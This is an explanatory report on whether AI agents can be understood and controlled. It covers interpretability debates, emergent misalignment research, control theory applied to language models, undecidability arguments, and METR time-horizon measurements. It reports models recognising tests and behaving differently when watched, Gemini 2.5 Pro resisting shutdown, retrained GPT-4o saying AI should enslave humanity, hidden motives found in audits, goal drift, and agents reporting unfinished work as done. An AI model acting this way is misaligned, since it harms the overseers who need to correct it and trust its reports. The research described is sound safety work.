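The DeepMind team's best example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests, so the result showed little about how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern that represented "this is a test", then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had fixed the test without understanding much of the network, and simple subtraction worked as well as any method based on sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is difficult to show that such an experiment has removed the model's recognition of the test, and not just disturbed the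 model in a way that causes bad behaviour.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internal workings. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down in the middle of a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that the cause was confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

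Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal of fully understanding models. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares full understanding to using a debugger on a program instead of scattering print statements through it. An engineer who fixes software by toggling settings until it works can't tell when the fix will fail. Gao argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may similarly stop working on the next generation of models without warning.

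Gao also thinks the field has advanced. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group did this in small models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, which is a different task from explaining an existing commercial model. Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations.

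Some commenters on the essay doubted the goal itself. One argued that a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind, and that answering even one question about it with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. Another supported Gao on different grounds, arguing that models trained against a partial signal, such as a probe for deception, may learn to evade it, and that a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

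The pragmatic approach has also been criticised in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which argues that judging interpretability by immediate usefulness pushes out work that would produce understanding. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, Wiblin describes a more modest hope of picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other safety methods covering what is missed.

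The DeepMind team has the stronger case for agents already in use, because its preferred methods have exposed faults in commercial models, while the most rigorous explanations still cover only small models. Gao's argument matters more for future models, because if nobody can explain why a tool works, its past success gives little assurance about a system that works differently.

### Why the results of training are hard to predict

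Some results of training are quite predictable. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. A common form of the curve is:

L = L₀ + a ÷ Cᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, and L₀ is the minimum loss, which more computing cannot reduce. Developers estimate L₀, a and b from small training runs, then use them to forecast the loss of larger runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computing would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above L₀. Pachocki writes that OpenAI came to rely on such gains from added computing around 2017, after seeing them in several projects.

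A developer may use the curve to forecast a new model's loss accurately and still be surprised by what the model does. Loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and two models with the same average can behave differently in a rare situation. For example, only one of them may ask before deleting a backup. Pachocki adds that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others, and that results become harder to interpret as models become more capable.

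The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further to write code with security flaws, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with programming.

According to Nature Asia's summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. But the retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. It said that AI should enslave humanity and sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The effect also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba. Because the researchers selected the questions, 20 per cent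 is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts control experiments that help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on code was not enough by itself. Training on insecure code did not produce it either when the prompts presented the code as educational. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the apparent purpose of writing it seems to matter. A plausible explanation is that training the model to covertly give users bad code strengthened a general pattern of harmful behaviour it had already learned from its training text.

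Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, describes research that supports this. Separate training runs produced the same internal pattern for general misalignment, and being broadly harmful gave a lower training loss than being harmful in only one area. The post says that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments did not predict the outcome. This account is second-hand, and Nature Asia says it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

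Small changes to the training can make the effect disappear. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Only one, trained on the financial advice, became broadly misaligned. Nobody has a theory that would have predicted which one.

Interpretability can help once people know what to look for. Researchers working with the DeepMind team prevented emergent misalignment by removing the activation patterns for unwanted concepts during training, without changing the data, but they already knew about the problem. A company that retrains an agent on its own repair scripts would test whether it writes good scripts, and might never test its answers on unrelated topics such as the future of humanity. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs a mature science that can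 predict when and why a change in training will cause misaligned behaviour. Gao mentions that singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn, might help explain generalization.

### How much understanding would be enough?

People mean different things by understanding a model. The least demanding is explaining a single output after the model has produced it. Researchers can sometimes do this, as in the addition case, and it is valuable after an accident. But it works best on short prompts, and knowing why an agent deleted one file isn't enough to predict what it will do with the next one.

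Auditing a model for hidden aims is harder, because the auditor doesn't know what the aim is or whether there is one. When Lindsey and colleagues examined the model with the hidden motive described above, features connected with the motive were active in every conversation, not just those where it was relevant, so a deeply trained aim may leave detectable traces in almost any conversation. Audits have already exposed problems, including Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, but they can't yet rule out hidden aims.

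Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit finds such an aim 15 per cent of the time when it exists. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6 per cent. Ten independent audits would find an existing aim about 80 per cent of the time, but repeated audits with the same tool may all miss the same thing. Developers who can search their own training data may do better. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that a clean result from their methods would be only very modest evidence of safety, and the 2026 results are only a small improvement.

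Controlling an unattended agent also requires predicting its behaviour over a whole class of situations. For example, an engineer would like to know that an agent will never delete a backup without permission, no matter what has filled the disk or how long the agent has been running. Tests can estimate this for situations like the ones tested, but nobody can derive it from the weights of a large language model. Even the first goal of Gao's ambitious plan is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model OpenAI released in 2018. In January 2026, researchers published AlgZoo, a collection of networks that nobody had yet interpreted, although each has fewer than 1,500 parameters.

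## Can a system be controlled without being understood?

People control many things they can't explain. Anaesthetists, for example, keep patients safely unconscious although researchers still disagree about how the drugs work. If controlling an AI agent required a complete explanation of its network, nobody could do it today, because researchers have yet to explain some networks that are millions of times smaller. Whether people can control an agent without such an explanation depends on what control has to include.

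### What full control would require

Full control of an unattended agent would have five parts. For the engineer who leaves an agent to repair the sales program overnight, they are:

1. She can set the agent's aims. It works towards a repaired program, and not towards something that merely resembles one, such as a program that no longer prints error messages.
2. She, or software acting for her, can see the parts of its state that matter. These include the diagnosis it is working from, and whether its context window still contains the order to leave the customer database alone.
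3. Its behaviour stays within bounds that she knows in advance, even when something unforeseen happens, such as the disk filling up.
4. She can stop it in time, which means before the damage, and it accepts the stop.
5. She can undo its effects.

No employer has this much control over a human employee, and few tasks need it. Strength in one part can also make up for weakness in another. If the engineer can restore every file in the morning, what the agent did to them overnight matters less. She can't recall an email that has gone to clients, so for emails she needs firm bounds or a way to stop the agent in time. Being able to stop it helps only if she or some software can detect the problem.

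### Controllability and observability

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, has exact definitions of steering and seeing. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán worked them out around 1960 for linear systems, in which each step follows from the last by fixed multiplications and additions:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers that describes the system completely. The operator chooses the input u and reads the measurement y. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B determines which parts of the state the input acts on, and C determines which parts the measurement depends on.

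A system is controllable if the operator can move it from any state to any other by choosing the inputs. It is observable if the operator can work out its state from the inputs and measurements over a number of steps. Kálmán's rank conditions turn both definitions into a calculation:

Controllable if rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

Observable if rank [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹] = n

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. B holds the directions in which the input moves the state immediately, AB holds the directions in which that input moves it one step later, and so on. If these directions include n independent ones, the operator can reach every state. The second condition is the same test for the measurements, with C, CA and so on stacked as rows.

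Suppose a system has a state of two numbers, with A = diag(0.9, 1.1), B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 0). The first number shrinks by 10 per cent at each step, responds to the input and appears in the measurement. The second grows by 10 per cent at each step and does neither. AB is (0.9, 0), which points in the same direction as B, so the controllability matrix has rank 1 when it needs rank 2. CA repeats the direction of C, so the system isn't observable either. If the first number starts at 1, the second at 0.01, and the operator does nothing, the state develops like this:

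| Step | First number (visible) | Second number (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.174 |

The hidden number is 1.6 times its original size after 5 steps and 117 times after 50. The operator sees only the visible number, which settles towards zero and gives no reason for concern. The example shows how a short test can miss a problem that grows large over a long run. It doesn't represent a large language model, which isn't linear, and nobody has shown that agents contain a hidden quantity that grows at a steady rate.

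The example would be harmless if the second factor were 0.9 instead of 1.1. The operator still couldn't see or steer the second number, but it would shrink toward zero on its own. Engineers can therefore tolerate parts they can't see or steer as long as those parts die out, but nobody knows how to check that in general for an agent.

### How far can people steer a language model?

The rank conditions do not apply to a language model, because its calculations are nonlinear and its state is a whole text, so researchers have measured controllability by experiment. An early attempt, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), treated a passage of text as the state and a prompt placed in front of it as the input. An algorithm searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen next token.

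They tried this on three open models, including Llama-7b. When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the search succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. When it was one of the model's 75 most probable next tokens, the search succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

These figures concern a single token, and the prompts could be strings that no person would write. They also show that a model can be easy to steer without being under control. The engineer wants there to be some outputs that the agent will never produce, whatever text enters its context window overnight.

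Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked a more practical question, which was whether ordinary requests can bring a model to any result a user might want. Their toolkit treats the model as a closed box and works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a property that software can score, such as how formal a story is on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into bins.
2. They start from one conversation opening, make many random requests, and record which bins the model's answers fall into. This is the reachable set for that opening.
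3. They repeat this from many openings and keep only the bins that the model reached every time. With enough openings, this gives a good estimate of the controllable set, which they define as the bins that the model can reach from at least 90 per cent of all openings.

The number of samples they need for each opening follows from a formula that assumes nothing about how the model works:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ ÷ N) ÷ log(1 − p))

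Here N is the number of bins, p is the lowest probability at which a bin counts as reachable, and δ is the accepted chance of missing at least one reachable bin. With ten bins and both p and δ at 5 per cent, 104 samples are enough.

Cheng and colleagues tested three open models with three or four billion parameters. The user asked for a story of a given formality, and after each attempt the model received templated feedback with the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. None of the models could reach the whole formality scale within five turns. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, note that Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the scale even after this feedback. When the first request included five worked examples, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B reached the whole scale by the fifth turn, with 95 per cent confidence, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The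 models often overshot, even though the feedback included the exact target.

A model that can reach every score may still miss the one a user asks for. In a comparison of Qwen models of different sizes, the larger ones could reach more of the scale, but even the version with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. The results depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B, for example, was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers. The leading commercial models are far larger, so they would probably do better, but Cheng and colleagues did not test them. The study also tested conversations, not agents using tools.

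The engineer could in principle use the method to test an agent, since Cheng and colleagues suggest using only two bins, safe and unsafe, when a finer division would need too many samples. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent damages the database in fewer than one run in 10,000, the engineer would need, by the formula, about 37,000 runs without any damage. Software can carry out many of these at once, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of request and starting point that the testers sampled, so a new kind of task would require new runs.

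A model can be steered by editing its weights or activations as well as by prompting, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on all three methods. So far, changing activations has mostly been less precise than prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using increasingly specific targets. A broad target was to express enthusiasm, a narrower one was to do so through celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest was to use the word "hooray". Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on how well they met the target, followed the instruction and read as fluent text.

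On Gemma-2-9B, prompts scored about 3 at every level of detail. The best activation method fell from 2.94 on the broadest targets to 1.72 on the narrowest, and another fell from 2.76 to 0.07. Ordinary instructions, which require no knowledge of the network, therefore gave finer control than intervening inside it. However, these tests covered tone and wording, and a model that uses a particular word on request may still disregard an instruction about a database when no one is supervising it.

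### Feedback inside the model

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that a system can be governed "without being fully understood", as jet engines and chemical plants were. Engineers measured a few important quantities while these systems ran and corrected them whenever they drifted. But the engineers had physical laws and approximate models to help them choose what to measure, and developers of language models mostly lack these.

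One controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe works at each layer of a network. A linear probe measures a property of the activation, such as negativity, and the operator sets an allowed range for that measurement. The controller acts only when the measurement is outside the range, making the smallest change to the activation that brings the measurement back to the edge of the range. On Llama-3-8B, this made the text less negative while keeping it natural. The same method slowed a simulated robot without reducing how often it completed its tasks.

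This requires some understanding, though not retraining or an explanation of the whole network. Somebody has to decide which property matters and show that the probe measures it. Negativity and speed are easy to label in examples, but "about to do something the engineer would object to" is much harder because it depends on the engineer and the situation as well as the model.

Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the exchange between an agent and the outside world the hardest part to control. A supervisor at this level can observe only the agent's actions and can intervene only by adding to its input. The supervisor can't predict how the outside world will respond, and by the time a correction arrives, the model has finished the computation that produced the last action. They would therefore use this kind of intervention as the last safeguard, with other controllers working inside the model. Researchers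 have so far designed those controllers separately and have not combined them into one system.

### Does mathematics rule out control?

Some researchers argue that the problem is unsolvable in principle. They start from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way.

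Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to harmful AI, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
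3. The new program harms people only if T eventually finishes. If T runs forever, the harmful part never starts.
4. The perfect checker could therefore tell us whether any program finishes on any input.
5. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. If so, no procedure can always let the superintelligence act when its actions would be harmless and always block it when they would be harmful.

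The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single test that is right about every program, which is much less than the paper's title suggests. Engineers can still build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and block the action whenever it does, though this also blocks some harmless actions. People can also avoid the problem by choosing which programs to run. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that designers can build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every such system to stop after a finite number of steps.

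A harness can easily end every agent run after 500 turns. If the machine also has a fixed amount of memory, the run always finishes and the halting problem doesn't arise. Somebody could then, in principle, check every case, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens. The obstacle for present agents is therefore the number of cases rather than undecidability, which no theory could remove. A better theory of generalization could help with the number of cases.

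Melo and colleagues' proposal doesn't cover today's large language models, which developers don't assemble from proven parts. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but think this can't help with superintelligence. They argue that people would want such a system to work on epidemics and poverty, which means giving it the state of the world as its input. The theorem doesn't establish this argument, which is about what people would find useful.

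It is often easier to prove something about an agent's surroundings than about the model. If a correctly built system gives the agent no route to the customer database, no output of the model can alter the database, however little anyone knows about the model. But this kind of proof doesn't cover what the agent does with the access it has.

### The case for control without understanding

Control without understanding is common in everyday life. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. They knew the usual dose and the common side effects, and could tell the patient to stop taking it. Shepherds direct dogs and managers direct accountants without knowing how brains work. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees without any information about the walls or the weather.

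The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think discussions of control concentrate too much on two extremes. One is aligning the model, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it works. The other is having a person approve every action, which gives up much of the benefit of automation or leads the person to approve actions without checking them. Methods that already work for other machines and software fall between these extremes. They include audits, monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a system when a measurement crosses a limit. An engineer can use all of these without knowing how the model arrives at its actions.

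Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism assumes that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Pachocki describes current models as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, which counts against this assumption in a field that matters a great deal for control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end makes its work harder to follow and control. They expect this to limit how much companies delegate, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Many companies now allow overnight runs, which are tasks of this kind. This may mean that control is good enough for business, or that the commercial pressure for caution is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

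They also argue that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to hurry would immediately be sent back for repair. This is reassuring as long as the minor tasks resemble the important ones, but an agent may do well on a hundred ten-minute jobs and still have a problem that only appears after six hours.

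The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control without alignment is enough. In a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people who find their framework useful in economics are unconvinced by their views on safety.

### How an agent differs from a drug, a dog or an accountant

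Feedback works only if the correction arrives before the error has grown too large. A thermostat has time to correct the temperature because a house cools slowly. An unsupervised agent can go from a harmless command to a damaging one in seconds, before an engineer can step in. Software can react fast enough, but only to problems that someone has set it up to detect. A response to Narayanan and Kapoor published by O'Reilly adds that AI acts in greater volume as well as faster. When companies turned away qualified women and minority applicants in the past, a person had to make each decision, and automation removes that limit on how many they can reject.

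Volume matters more because agents are copies. A company's 1,000 accountants are different people and will mostly make different mistakes, but if the company runs 1,000 agents on the same model, a situation that misleads one will probably mislead many of the others. Copying also helps developers, who can study one copy to learn about all of them. Once they find a fault, they can correct it in every copy at once.

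Doctors can rely on drug trials because new patients' bodies work much like trial participants' bodies, and shepherds have thousands of years of experience with dogs. Experience with AI models goes out of date quickly because developers replace them every few months, and each new model can do things the last one could not. The tasks change too, and Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that no training procedure can list in advance all the users, tasks and surroundings that a model will meet.

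An agent can also take its overseers into account. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so its good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than that of a drug, which works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Accountants also behave better when they are being audited. Employers manage this because accountants could lose their salaries, reputations and freedom, and because their colleagues may notice something wrong. An agent has no career to protect, and if it works overnight, its only colleagues may be copies of itself.

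The comparison with drugs and employees therefore holds better for some parts of control than for others. The engineer can keep the agent away from the database and limit its spending without understanding the model, because she can measure and block access and spending from outside. She can't control its aims this way. Audits can't yet reliably identify them, and, like those of the coin-collecting agent, they may look right until the situation changes. She therefore has to rely on how the agent behaved on earlier tasks, and that record is least informative about runs longer than any it has completed.

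## How long can agents work alone, and what goes wrong as runs get longer?

An agent's record on short tasks is weak evidence of how it will do on long ones, so researchers have tried to measure how its chance of success changes with task length. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. People often confuse it with a figure that AI companies publish, which is how long agents run for their users.

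### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that software can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
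3. It runs each agent six times on every task. Reviewers then check any run that may have passed in a way the task's designers did not intend.
4. It fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.

The curve has two parameters for each agent:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

An agent's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β), where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours.

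An agent's time horizon is different from how long it runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in an afternoon. An agent that has run for 24 hours, on the other hand, may have spent most of that time on a fault that a person could fix in an hour. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like the engineer's broken sales program, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

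On tasks about as long as its 50 per cent horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR times people who are new to each project, so it compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who knows the code. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

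### The 2026 figures

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks and too few hard ones remained to show where it would start to fail. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

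On 20 November, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which include tasks far longer than those in the old set. According to a report by The Information, relayed in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Progress has therefore been near the top of the range Cotra expected. However, Faisal reports that no model met the required standard on work that depends on judgement.

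The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version of the test introduced in January, has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, so METR's method may understate what agents can do.

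Making a task ten times longer can add a little difficulty for AI or a lot, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

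Horizons look much shorter on work that companies need done. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's horizon extrapolated from other benchmarks. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Because Naam used extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. It is still a good reason not to hand an agent a week of ordinary work just because its estimated horizon is 40 hours.

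### How long agents run in practice

Most people use agents in short bursts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, and then became slightly shorter.

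Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, because Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at the time. The company also notes that this horizon is not directly comparable to the median turn length. An agent may need far less than five hours to do five hours of human work, and the turns come from interactive sessions, in which someone is usually nearby. The median turn is therefore weak evidence about runs that an engineer starts before going home.

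Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. About a third of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, which nobody is there to make when the agent runs overnight.

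Anthropic also used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls from other companies' agents. Of these, 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 300 calls a night would take two or three irreversible actions each night. The number would probably be lower for an agent that only repairs code and higher for one that handles customer complaints.

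OpenAI's figures are more recent and describe heavier use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70 per cent of users gave its Codex agent a task that would take a person over an hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As recently as May, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Nobody can review three days of an agent's actions in one day while also doing their own job, so at least some of that work must have run unattended.

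But these agents often had human help on longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over roughly the same period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have been minor, and some of the agents might have succeeded without them. But unlike METR's tests, in which agents work alone, OpenAI's success rates don't show how reliably agents can complete tasks of this length unsupervised.

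### From half the time to nearly always

Few people would leave a customer database with an agent that succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the lengths at which an agent is more reliable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

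success = 2^(−t ÷ T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon. If T₅₀ is 16 hours, the agent succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks. A 32-hour task is like two 16-hour tasks in a row, so it succeeds on a quarter of those. To find the 80 per cent horizon, set success to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = 16 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 16 × 0.322 ≈ 5.2 hours

By the same calculation, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, or two days' work, would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours).

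This model fitted METR's original data well, considering that it has only one parameter. But in February 2026 Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a second parameter, k:

success = 2^(−(t ÷ T₅₀)ᵏ)

If k is 1, this is the original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6. For a 16-hour horizon, the two versions give these success rates:

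| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 81% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

Agents are therefore better at very long tasks than the original model predicted, but worse at short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon shrinks from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds.

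A mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the average failure rate fall during a run even if no single attempt becomes safer. Most attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so the attempts that survive are mainly at easy tasks. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it always succeeded at a third of the tasks and always failed at another third. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes more trustworthy the longer it runs.

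METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, Ord's original formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of 35 minutes, while Hamilton's gives two minutes.

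These figures also don't measure safety. The engineer cares about how an agent fails, and one that gives up and leaves everything as it was fails METR's test without doing her any harm.

### How errors build up

Chen and colleagues list some typical failures in long runs: agents lose track of earlier decisions, report a half-finished job as done, or drift away from the goal. The simplest cause is that the chance of an error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one error ruins the task, its chance of success drops to half after 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, that takes 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step allows a task ten times as long.

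*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether the chance of an error stays the same from step to step. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then asked them to look up a few words at each turn and keep a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy at each step still fell as the run went on. It fell further when the researchers put errors into the record of earlier turns, and this effect also appeared in larger models.

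Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn, and Claude Sonnet 4 432. Both date from 2025, and newer models should do better. Agents can also recover from errors they can see, as when a test fails after a bad edit. Errors that nothing exposes are more dangerous, such as the wrong diagnosis that the engineer's agent wrote into its notes in the first hour.

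### Drifting goals and lost instructions

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the aim or limits it was given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal for trading simulated stocks, then exposed them to pressure towards a competing goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test, but every model drifted to some extent. As the text got longer, the models became more likely to continue whatever pattern the earlier actions had set, and this tendency correlated with drift.

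*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation and found that most resisted the pressure. But when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters wherever one agent takes over another's work, for example when a company uses a cheap model for the first few hours and a better one to finish.

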